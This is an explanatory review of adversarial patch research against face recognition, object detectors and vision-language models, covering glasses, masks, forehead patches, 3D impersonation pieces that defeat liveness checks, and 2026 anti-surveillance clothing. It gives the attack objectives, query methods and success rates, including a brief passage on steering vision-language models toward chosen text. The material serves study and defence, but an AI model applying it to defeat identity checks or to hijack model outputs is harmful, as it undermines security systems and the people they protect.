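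Some of the newer results on image-text models come from attacks that are not universal. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* computes new changes for every picture by querying the target model. It scores the attack by how closely the model's answer matches a chosen text, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack scored between 0.83 and 0.86 on three older open models, compared with about 0.42 to 0.50 for unattacked pictures on older open models. The newer models resisted slightly better, with scores of 0.81 on Qwen2-VL, 0.77 on Claude 3.5 and 0.76 on GPT-4V.

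*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* provides more direct evidence with its universal patch for infrared cameras. In some examples, CLIP ViT-L/14 identified people with at least 96% confidence before the attack and labelled them as zebras, giraffes or a frisbee afterwards. The much larger EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 made similar mistakes. The patch also lowered the scores of models that write captions from these networks' features, from 68.0 to 52.8 for LLaVA-1.6, from 70.2 to 51.8 for BLIP-2 and from 72.9 to 53.4 for InstructBLIP. Infrared pictures contain no colour and probably differ from most of these models' training images, so such a patch might affect the same models less on ordinary photographs.

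## What can patches do to face recognition?

An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, but most face recognition systems must recognize people who did not appear in the training data. The network therefore turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system compares embeddings to decide whether two faces match. A patch succeeds if it changes the result of that comparison.

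### How a system matches two faces

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, describe the usual steps. A camera records video, a detector finds the faces in each frame, and a program crops each face and aligns it to a standard position. A network $f$ then computes the embedding $f(x)$ of the aligned face $x$. The system compares this with the stored embeddings of enrolled people, usually by cosine similarity:

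$$\cos(f(x_a), f(x_b)) = \frac{f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)}{\|f(x_a)\|\,\|f(x_b)\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. Two photographs of one person might give (3, 1) and (2, 1), which have a similarity of 0.99. A photograph of someone else might give (−1, 3), whose similarity to (3, 1) is 0. Because the formula divides by both lengths, a patch can change the similarity only by changing the direction of the final embedding, not its length.

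In verification, the system compares a face with the stored embedding of the person it is claimed to be. In identification, it searches the whole database for the most similar person. Both normally accept a match only if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets according to how many false matches are tolerable. Zolfi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.38, which gave a false match rate of 1%. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) report in *AdvHat* that the threshold for the face recognition model ArcFace rises from 0.328 to 0.823 as the tolerated false match rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

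An attack's success can depend on the system's similarity threshold. Suppose a patch lowers someone's similarity to their own stored embedding from 0.9 to 0.5. A system with a threshold of 0.8 no longer recognises them, but one with a threshold of 0.4 still does. A higher threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

### Why impersonation is harder than dodging

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, use the similarity itself as the loss. Writing $x'$ for the picture of the wearer with the patch, and $e$ for a reference embedding, the two losses are

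$$L_{\text{dodge}} = \cos(f(x'),\, e_{\text{own}}), \qquad L_{\text{impersonate}} = -\cos(f(x'),\, e_{\text{target}})$$

The program minimises either the dodging loss or the impersonation loss. Dodging lets the embedding turn in any direction away from the wearer's own, while impersonation requires it to turn towards one particular person's.

Impersonation can require a smaller turn than dodging. A similarity of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, turning the wearer's embedding 23 degrees straight towards the target's is enough to match the target, and the face still matches the wearer. Dodging would require a turn of more than 68 degrees if the face started exactly at its stored embedding. The difficulty with impersonation is finding the right direction. Many networks use embeddings of 512 numbers, and with that many dimensions,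 a turn in a random direction usually leaves the similarity to any given stranger within about 0.1 of zero.

Impersonation patches can also overfit the photographs used to compute them. In *On adversarial patches* (2019), glasses computed for ArcFace reached a mean similarity to the target of 0.65 on the training photographs but only 0.36 on test photographs.

### Glasses made for one wearer

Sharif and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with their printed glasses in 2016. Their networks were classifiers with one class per person, so the losses used class probabilities instead of cosine similarity. One network was trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Three of the researchers, whom both networks were trained to recognise, wore the glasses in a room without exterior windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera and changing pose slightly. When they weren't wearing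 the glasses, both networks classified every picture of them correctly.

The table gives the share of pictures in which each attack worked. In the last column, an attack counts only if the network also gave the target a probability above 0.85 (smaller network) or 0.90 (larger network).

| People known to the network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
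| 10 | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, while impersonation depended heavily on the pair of people. The researchers assigned the targets at random, and the failures show why the method shouldn't be judged by its best examples. Wearer C was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the smaller network's training pictures, and glasses of the standard size never fooled that network when he wore them. His results there come from larger frames that covered 10% of the picture instead of about 6%. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

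In purely digital tests, impersonation succeeded in every attempt on these two networks, but in 91.7% of attempts on a third that recognized 2,622 celebrities. The researchers suggest that with so many classes, the regions the network assigns to other people can lie between those of the wearer and the target.

They computed each pair of glasses from a set of photographs of the wearer, so the glasses had to work on new pictures of that person but not on anyone else. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) took a step towards universal glasses by training a network to generate the designs. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, this made the designs independent of the attacker's face.

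### A sticker against ArcFace

The *AdvHat* attack used a rectangular sticker on a hat to make ArcFace fail to recognise the wearer. Komkov and Petiushko computed a separate sticker for each of ten people by minimising cosine similarity and penalising roughness. They reported the similarities rather than a success rate because success depends so much on the threshold.

In most cases, adding the sticker to the hat lowered the wearer's similarity to their own reference photograph by more than 0.5. Only one of the ten people still had a similarity above 0.2. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose similarity was already lower before the attack. For nearly everyone, the picture with the sticker was more similar to at least one of 1,000 unrelated people than to the wearer's reference photograph, although the researchers had not aimed for that.

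They then photographed four of the people again with different head positions and lighting. The stickers still worked, but less well. The stickers also had a weaker effect on other face recognition networks. Many of them seemed to show raised eyebrows, and Komkov and Petiushko point out that eyebrows are important when people recognise faces, but they did not test whether eyebrows caused the effect.

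### One mask for everyone

Zolfi and colleagues made the first physical patch for face recognition that was meant to work on any wearer, a pattern printed on a face mask. The change to the loss is small. Instead of photographs of one wearer, the program draws photographs of many people, and compares each with that person's own embedding:

$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta}\left[\cos\big(f(R_\theta(p, x)),\, e_x\big)\right] + \lambda\, TV(p)$$

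Here $R_\theta$ fits the mask $p$ to the face in picture $x$ using a 3D model of the face, with random changes $\theta$ in position, brightness and noise. The vector $e_x$ is the stored embedding of the person in the picture, and $TV$ is the roughness penalty. They used five photographs of each of 100 people.

On 200 new people, the mask reduced the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Masks computed separately for each person lowered it by only about 0.1 more. Universality weakened the attack much less here than in the ImageNet experiments, perhaps because aligned faces resemble one another far more than ImageNet photographs do, and because a mask covers a large part of the face, always in the same place.

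Masks computed on one network also affected others. A mask made for a 100-layer version of ArcFace reduced the average similarity to 0.17 on a 50-layer version, 0.18 on a 34-layer version and 0.28 on an 18-layer version. All the networks were ResNets, so this was transfer between similar architectures. *FACESEC*, which compares attacks on five face recognition systems, finds that an attacker without access to a system gains much more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data.

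In the physical test, thirty volunteers walked along a corridor with a security camera, once with no mask and once with each of several masks. The system counted a person as identified only if it recognised them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. This was a white-box test, because the system used the same network as the optimisation.

| Mask | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
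|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Plain blue | 53.0% |
| Random colours | 54.8% |
| Lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Universal pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Universal pattern on paper | 4.6% |

The system identified one of 30 volunteers when they wore a fabric mask printed with the universal pattern. It identified at least 25 when they wore no mask or any one of the four unoptimised masks.

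Covering half the face causes some of the effect, but the pattern causes much more. Zolfi and colleagues confirmed this by digitally replacing the adversarial mask with a plain blue one in the recorded frames, which raised the recognition rate from 5.7% to 57.3%. The optimised masks looked somewhat like the lower half of a man's face, even when the program had used only pictures of women. The researchers suggest this may reflect a bias in the networks.

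### A forehead patch found by queries

The mask required access to a network's gradients. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used only the similarity scores a model returned. Their program builds a symmetrical grey pattern for the forehead from soft spots. At each step, it tries a batch of random spots and keeps the one that lowers the similarity score most. The search took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to ArcFace.

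The table shows how often the patch pushed the similarity below the threshold on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs. The program did not use FaceNet or SphereFace to compute the patch.

| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

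The ArcFace result is strong evidence that the optimisation matters, because neither control had much effect. The transfer to FaceNet is weaker evidence, because a piece of a stranger's forehead already fooled that network in 68.2% of cases and the optimised pattern added only about 18 percentage points.

Patches worked better when the pattern was restricted. Success on ArcFace fell to 70.1% when the program could use colour and to 65.4% when the two halves could differ. Removing restrictions should allow a better patch in principle, but it also gives a random search more patterns to try.

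Kaznacheev and colleagues call their patch universal, but their algorithm takes two photographs of the same person as input, and they do not make clear whether everyone in the tests shared one patch. The result is therefore better evidence of what an attacker can do with queries than of universality.

Ten people also wore printed patches while walking towards the camera in one-minute videos, filmed indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the database, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The table of physical results has no figures for the same people without a patch or with an ordinary rectangle, so the results, especially FaceNet's, are hard to interpret.

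### One face-paint pattern for twenty people

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) provide such controls in a larger physical test. They optimised simple patterns of stripes or chevrons to work on many people, then painted these patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers. The paint covers much more of the face than most patches do. They took 1,120 photographs and tested ten networks, setting the thresholds with unpainted pictures from the same sessions. The table shows how often some of the networks correctly matched photographs of the same person.

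| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| TransFace, a transformer | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The same pattern had looked far more effective earlier, when the researchers used an image generator to add it to existing photographs and average accuracy fell to 26.2%. But TransFace, the network they had optimised the pattern on, still recognised nine out of ten painted faces. The researchers note that good lighting and high image quality made their test harder for an attacker than many everyday conditions.

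All three transformers stayed above 90% on the painted faces. Network size is a poorer guide to resistance, since the smallest IResNet resisted the paint better than the largest. FaceNet was the easiest to fool here, and easier to fool than ArcFace in the forehead experiment, so a success rate measured only on FaceNet probably exaggerates the risk to newer systems.

### A generator that makes a patch for each pair of people

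In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing trained a network that takes a picture of the wearer and a picture of the target and produces a patch for that pair in a single pass. The attacker can reuse the network for new pairs without further training, but each patch is meant for one pair, so the patches are not universal.

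The impersonation loss has two terms. The pull term, $1 - \cos(z_{adv}, z_t)$, falls as the patched picture's embedding $z_{adv}$ approaches the target's embedding $z_t$. The push term moves $z_{adv}$ away from the wearer's own embedding. It has half the weight of the pull term, and a margin of 0.3 keeps it from dominating. The dodging loss uses only the similarity to the wearer.

The paper's most striking figure is a fall in mean average precision (mAP) from 90% to 0.4% in pedestrian re-identification, where a system uses the whole body and clothing to find the same person in pictures from other cameras. The system ranks all the stored pictures by similarity, and mAP is high if the pictures of the right person come near the top. The table shows mAP for the network used to train the generator and for another network not used in training.

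| Patch | OSNet, used in training | ResNet-50, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, natural-looking | 5% | 43% |

The ordinary patch transferred completely in this test, although both networks were trained on the same pedestrian dataset. The natural-looking patch transferred much less well, and ResNet-50 still ranked a correct picture first 87% of the time. The attack also weakened when Claudel and colleagues made the patch three times smaller, with mAP recovering to 60%.

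Impersonating a face was much harder. On FaceNet, 27% of attempts succeeded, meaning that the similarity to the target exceeded a fixed threshold. On average, the patch raised the similarity to the target from 18% to 48% but only lowered the similarity to the wearer from 75% to 69%, so the typical patched face was still more similar to the wearer than to the target. A verification system with a low threshold could match such a face to both people, while an identification system that has enrolled the wearer would usually still identify the wearer.

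On a ResNet50, 54% of attempts succeeded, and the average similarity was 77% to the target and 76% to the wearer. But this network rated even unrelated faces about 66% to 68% similar before the attack, so the target's score did not have to rise as far. Claudel and colleagues also list success rates of 4.7% for *AdvHat* and 9.1% for the adversarial glasses. The comparison with *AdvHat* is not very informative, because Komkov and Petiushko designed their sticker for dodging. All of these results are digital, and Claudel and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

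### Access control and liveness checks

Impersonation is the main threat to a phone or door that unlocks by face recognition, because a person who only evades recognition stays locked out. These systems often include a liveness check, also called face anti-spoofing, which tests whether a real face is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, a screen or a mask. Some use depth or infrared sensors as well as an ordinary camera. Yang and colleagues show that flat patches leave visible traces in depth and infrared images, so a detector can easily find them.

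Some adversarial patches are 3D-printed pieces that follow the shape of a face, each computed for one attacker and one target. In digital tests on a commercial recognition service, these pieces succeeded in 87% to 89% of impersonation attempts, compared with 36% to 43% for flat patches covering the same area.

Yang and colleagues then tested 50 pairs physically. On three commercial recognition services, the pieces raised the average similarity to the target from 9–24% to 75–84%. Four commercial liveness services accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 attackers. The hardest test required the attacker to pass both recognition and the liveness check on the same device, using two phones and two access control systems from unnamed makers. The attacks succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts on one device, and in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 attempts on the other three.

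This is good evidence that commercial liveness checks could fail in 2023. We can infer little from it about universal patches, because the attackers used a separate 3D object for each pair of people. None of the universal designs described above attempts impersonation. A universal impersonation patch would have to move each person's embedding towards the same target from a different starting point.

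A limit on the number of attempts also protects a door or a phone. If an attack works 16% of the time and attempts are independent, five attempts give a 58% chance of getting in. Sharif and colleagues note that their two weakest impersonations might be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts, but neither ever worked under their stricter acceptance threshold.

Researchers have targeted commercial services since the first experiments. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used queries to impersonate people on Face++, a commercial service that they had trained to recognise ten people. The impersonation worked for all four pairs of people, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, but the researchers added the glasses to image files rather than printing them. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* lists a case study in which a team from MITRE, an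 American research organisation, carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service, combining the adversarial attack with conventional intrusion techniques such as finding valid accounts.

### Dodging a real camera

A person who wants to avoid surveillance only needs to dodge recognition. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested this on a commercial face recognition camera without access to its internals. They computed patches on three public networks and showed them on a phone screen held in front of part of the face. Five volunteers each tested five patches per method, with five trials per patch.

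The camera failed to identify people correctly in 48% of trials with one version of the attack and 56% with a smoother version. Three earlier methods, including Zolfi and colleagues', caused failures in 24% to 28%. The researchers report that the camera still recognised people when the screen was black or white or showed a random pattern, so covering part of the face does not explain the failures. But each patch was made for one person, and five volunteers are too few to show how the rate would vary across a population. The researchers did not test the manufacturer's defences against such attacks.

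The same patches had little apparent effect on Face++, where the similarity between the clean and patched pictures stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. Without knowing the service's threshold, it is hard to say whether scores in that range would count as a match.

Surveillance systems can also combine many frames, which makes dodging harder than the single-frame rate suggests. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, the system recognised people wearing the printed half-faces in about 30% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of seven or more matches in any given ten would be about 1%. Yet the system identified at least 25 of the 30 volunteers, so the matches must have come in runs, perhaps when the face was closer to the camera. In the forehead experiment, ArcFace still identified the wearer in 28% to 37% of frames. The two tests used different databases and rules, but a system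 that combines frames might well have recognised many of those wearers too.

A strict match threshold, by contrast, makes dodging easier. Several of Borsukiewicz and colleagues' volunteers said that the face paint stopped their phones from unlocking with Face ID, Apple's face recognition system. The researchers did not measure this, but they suggest that phones use an especially strict threshold because a false match would have serious consequences. They also expect dodging to work better in searches of very large databases, where it is harder to tell people apart.

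Human review helps mainly against impersonation, because a false match gives a guard two faces to compare. Successful dodging may produce no alert, leaving the guard nothing to check unless the patch attracts attention. Kaznacheev and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably notice their forehead patch. Sharif and colleagues chose glasses, and Zolfi and colleagues chose face masks, because people commonly wear them, but neither team tested whether a guard would find the printed patterns suspicious.

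## What can patches do to object detectors?

A face recognition system can compare faces only after an object detector has found them in the picture. The detector draws a box around each object and gives the box a label and a confidence score. An attack on a classifier can only produce a wrong label, but an attack on a detector can also make it miss an object or report one that isn't there.

Brown and colleagues predicted in 2017 that a toaster patch would only add a toaster to a detector's output. This is plausible because a detector can detect several objects in one picture, so a toaster in one box need not displace a banana in another.

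### How a detector chooses its boxes

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, tested a different kind of patch on the detector YOLOv3. Detectors of this family divide the picture into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes. For each box, the network computes a position and size, a probability that the box contains any object at all (its objectness), and a probability for each class on the assumption that it does. A grid of 13 by 13 cells with three boxes each would give 507 candidates. The score of box $b$ for class $c$ is

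$$s_{b,c} = P_b(\text{object}) \times P_b(c \mid \text{object})$$

The program drops every box that scores below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily.

The table shows how an attack could change the result for a picture of a dog on a lawn, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.5.

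| Box | Objectness | Likeliest class | Score | Detector's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the dog, no attack | 0.90 | Dog (0.95) | 0.86 | Dog |
| Around the dog, hidden | 0.20 | Dog (0.95) | 0.19 | Nothing |
| Around the dog, relabelled | 0.90 | Sheep (0.80) | 0.72 | Sheep |
| Around a patch on the grass | 0.90 | Toaster (0.90) | 0.81 | Toaster |

To hide a dog from a detector, a patch must lower the score of every box that fits the dog, because if only the best box is suppressed, the detector will report the next best. To make the detector report a toaster that isn't there, a patch needs to produce just one high-scoring box anywhere in the picture. To relabel the dog, a patch has to change the class probabilities while keeping the objectness score high, so a patch that hides objects well may be bad at relabelling them.

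Researchers usually measure a detector's performance by mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If two squares are 100 pixels wide and one lies 50 pixels to the right of the other, the overlap is 5,000/15,000, or 0.33, below the common threshold of 0.5.

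To compute the score for one class, a program ranks all the reported boxes by confidence and works down the list. As it finds more of the real objects, the share of correct boxes usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Missing a real dog and confidently reporting a dog that isn't there both lower the score, so a drop in mAP doesn't show by itself whether a patch hid real objects or caused false detections.

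### A patch that suppresses objects elsewhere

An earlier method, DPatch, came close to the outcome Brown and colleagues had predicted. It searches for a patch that makes the detector report only one object, at the patch's location. Lee and Kolter found that the detector often reported this object with high confidence but still detected everything else.

They suspect that DPatch leaves boxes elsewhere in the image because of its objective. The desired object lies in one grid cell, which dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, removing the other boxes reduces the loss very little.

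Lee and Kolter instead searched for a patch that maximises the detector's error on the real objects, so every cell that overlaps one of those objects contributes to the loss. Their patch covered about 4% to 8% of the picture, and they optimised it over many pictures and random positions, so it is universal. The table shows mAP on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, for patches restricted to valid colours.

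| Score threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

Lee and Kolter summarise the result as a fall in mAP from 55.4% to single digits, but the two figures come from different confidence thresholds. A higher threshold lowers mAP even without an attack, because the detector discards correct boxes with low scores. At equal thresholds, the patch removed between 75% and 82% of the original mAP.

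DPatch did only slightly more damage than a random image, so much of its effect may come from covering part of the scene. That doesn't explain the effect of Lee and Kolter's patch, which did far more damage under the same range of sizes and positions.

Some of the drop probably comes from the detector reporting objects that aren't there. Lee and Kolter's patch had zebra-like stripes, and at the lowest threshold zebras had the lowest average precision of any class (1.3%). In sample pictures, most of the candidate boxes were at the patch. Brown and colleagues were therefore partly right about where the detector would respond, but this patch also suppressed detection of the objects around it.

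A patch can affect detections elsewhere in the scene, even though objects have separate boxes, because the cells' receptive fields overlap and the patch can disturb features that more distant cells use. This effect normally weakens with distance, as in a convolutional classifier.

Lee and Kolter found the same pattern in a physical test, in which they printed the patch on ordinary paper and filmed it with a webcam in natural light. The patch had less effect on objects farther from it. When it was at the side of the picture, it had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and even then it failed to suppress some that the detector was confident about. It could also suppress moving objects, as long as the patch stayed still.

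Lee and Kolter suggest that a sign on a pavement could hide pedestrians, cars and street signs from a self-driving car. Their webcam test only weakly supports this, because they present example frames instead of a success rate, and a car's distance from the sign would change as it approached. During optimisation, they tilted the patch by at most 5 degrees and rotated it within the picture by at most 10 degrees.

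Lee and Kolter's experiment shows that the 2017 prediction can't be a general rule for patches. It doesn't directly contradict the prediction, because they did not test a toaster patch computed on classifiers. Whether a detector still finds the other objects in a scene depends partly on what the attacker optimises the patch to do.

### Hiding objects from DETR

Distance should be less of an obstacle to a patch in DETR, a detector that feeds the features from a convolutional network into a transformer. The convolutional network, a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, produces a grid of feature vectors, each of which becomes a token. A patch in one corner can therefore affect an object in the opposite corner within a single self-attention layer.

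Lovisotto and colleagues tested patch attacks on the object detector DETR using 100 COCO images, with a small patch near the top left corner of each. They designed the patch to push DETR's predictions towards "background", the class for no object. In some versions, they added their attention loss, which makes the other tokens attend more to one token at the patch.

They also left out every box, real or predicted, that had more than half of its area inside the patch. This excludes false detections within the patch and objects that the patch mostly covered, so the remaining score is a fairly direct measure of the patch's effect on the rest of the image. The table gives mAP for patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which covered less than 0.64% of the image. The models with a finer grid have twice the resolution in the features that enter the transformer.

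| Model | No patch | Ordinary loss | Ordinary and attention loss | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0% | 34.9% | 21.0% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7% | 34.7% | 4.2% | 10.2% |

With the attention loss, the patch made the ResNet-101 model miss nearly all the objects. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels, less than 0.36% of the image, lowered the score to 9.8%, compared with 37.9% when the attack used only the ordinary loss. The attack targeted one of at least 625 tokens, and Lovisotto and colleagues traced the effect to that token.

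On the same model, the attention loss was just as effective by itself, even though it does not include the detector's output. Capturing attention was not enough to fool the classifiers attacked by Patch-Fool. This may be because a classifier must always output a label, so the attacker has to supply evidence for a wrong one. A detector that loses the information about an object can output no detection, which is the goal of this attack.

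The ordinary loss sometimes matched or beat the attention loss used alone. With the smallest patch, the two did about equal damage on the standard ResNet-50 model, and the ordinary loss did more damage on the version with the finer grid (27.7% compared with 32.6%).

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to their attack. This is true of the four models they tested when the attack includes the attention loss, but under the ordinary loss, the performance of a smaller ResNet-50 model fell the most. The four models also come in only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

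They applied the attention loss only to the first transformer layer because they suspected that large features from the convolutional network make the transition between the two fragile. If they are right, a patch could use the convolutional layers to produce a long feature vector, which the first attention layer could turn into a key with very high scores, concentrating attention on the patch.

Each patch was made for a single image, with white-box access to the model, and stayed in one position. The results show how far a tiny patch's influence can extend in DETR, but they don't show that one patch could suppress the objects in any scene. The scores also can't be compared directly with Lee and Kolter's, because Lovisotto and colleagues averaged over several overlap requirements, while Lee and Kolter required an overlap of 0.5.

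### Patches that people wear

Under Lee and Kolter's attack, YOLOv3 still detected "person" better than any other class, with an average precision of 23.1% at a threshold of 0.5, the default for live detection. For someone who wants to hide from a detector, wearing the patch is easier than suppressing detections from a distance, and it places the patch inside the boxes that it has to suppress.

In 2019, Thys and colleagues used a patch to make a detector miss the person carrying it. According to Futurism, a person could print the patch and hang it round their neck, and it hid test subjects from automated surveillance software. This is almost the reverse of the toaster prediction, which reports an extra object.

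Patches are harder to use on fabric than on a flat sheet, because fabric stretches and folds as the wearer walks, so the camera never records exactly the pattern that the program optimised. The camera's height matters too. A camera 3 metres above the wearer's chest views a flat pattern there at an angle of about 63 degrees from a horizontal distance of 1.5 metres. Lennon and colleagues found that classifier patches had already lost most of their effect at such angles. From 9 metres the angle is only 18 degrees, but the pattern looks about a third as wide.

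Distance also weakened the patches in the phone-camera tests of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. A person walking towards a camera passes through many distances and angles, and a single detection may be enough to trigger an alert.

Newer research also tries to make the clothing less conspicuous. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a garment that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until the wearer heats it to reveal a hidden pattern. They report that it evades both visible-light and infrared detection. The wearer can avoid standing out for most of the day, though people nearby can see the pattern while it is active.

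Hiding a person's body from a detector also doesn't necessarily hide their identity. A patch on a shirt can lower the score of the box around the person, but it leaves their face unchanged, and a separate face detector may still find it.

### Adversarial clothing in 2026

Public interest in such clothing grew in the summer of 2026. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* (2026) presented a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, who had tested it on an open-source YOLO detector. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, reported watching it in action. Such a demonstration can show that the effect is possible, but patches often transfer poorly between detectors, so success with one is weak evidence that the shirt would fool a camera running different software.

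Shoppers can already buy garments marketed as giving some protection from surveillance. The products in the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* range from an $8 face mask to a $770 piece of designer clothing. The review cites critics who think such fashion does more to raise awareness of surveillance than to change it.

The noRecognition project, run by Kansas City cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen, attracted particular attention. In June, he was testing patterns on ten surveillance models, but testing printed fabric with physical cameras was still a goal, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). He presented the project in August at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. A crowdfunding campaign with a $5,000 target soon raised more than $40,000.

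By then Swearingen had run about 31 million tests, nearly all of them digital. He and the car channel Donut Media had also covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a camera made by Flock, whose systems read number plates and identify vehicles. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

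### What noRecognition has tested

TechSpot also repeats the claim that Swearingen's system has produced patterns that can defeat all 11 detection models he tested, but the project states that no single pattern defeats all of them. Swearingen says in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he has beaten each model individually and is still looking for one pattern that works on many at once. A pattern can therefore be universal in that it works on new pictures, yet still fail against some detectors.

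The 11 models include software associated with Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI. One is a detector extracted from a real surveillance camera. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that, in the best result against this detector, it missed its target in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). The project reports a 90% miss rate for the older open-source detector YOLOv5.

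These are white-box results with simulated printing and a simulated camera. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes a useful control. The project compares each pattern with a plain black panel of the same size, which separates the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the wearer.

With 240 independent cases, the margin of error from chance would be about six percentage points either way. Selection could introduce a larger error. If the program chose its best pattern by testing many candidates on the same 240 cases, that pattern's score would probably be too high, and testing it on new pictures would give a fairer estimate.

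Even if the 61.7% rate is accurate, the patch would offer limited protection on video. If the detector's errors were independent from frame to frame, it would miss the wearer in five frames in a row only about 9% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar, so the true figure could be much higher, but measuring it would require a test with moving people.

The car test used a real camera, and its outcome was more mixed than the first announcement suggested. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that in Donut Media's footage, the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower its confidence by a little over 15 percentage points.

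The camera still detected the car when the pattern was on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

A plain wrap over the windows might also have lowered the detector's confidence, since windows help make a car recognizable. Carscoops does not mention a test with a plain wrap, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from the pattern. Zolfi and colleagues used this kind of control for their face masks.

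Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* points out that the public physical evidence consists of one test on one Flock camera, with no independent audit or raw logs. The test makes it credible that an adversarial wrap can sometimes stop a real camera from triggering, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with a different car or camera, or on a different day.

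### Lighting, camera position and retraining

The day before the car test, the security specialist Schneier (2026) raised a broader objection in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*. He worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater", referring to the whole market, not noRecognition in particular. He sees no reason to trust the garments without serious testing, and adds that even one that passed could stop working against a new version of the recognition software.

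noRecognition acknowledges the first problem for its own clothes. It describes tests with real fabric, ink, lenses, lighting and camera angles as a later phase, according to *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*. Each of these can change the colours or shapes that reach the detector.

A pattern that becomes popular may stop working, because camera makers can add pictures of it to their training data and teach the detector to report the person wearing it. Swearingen therefore keeps his strongest patterns off the internet, and each garment in his limited run has a pattern generated for one buyer. This gives camera makers less to train on, but it also means that a successful test of one shirt would be weak evidence that another works.

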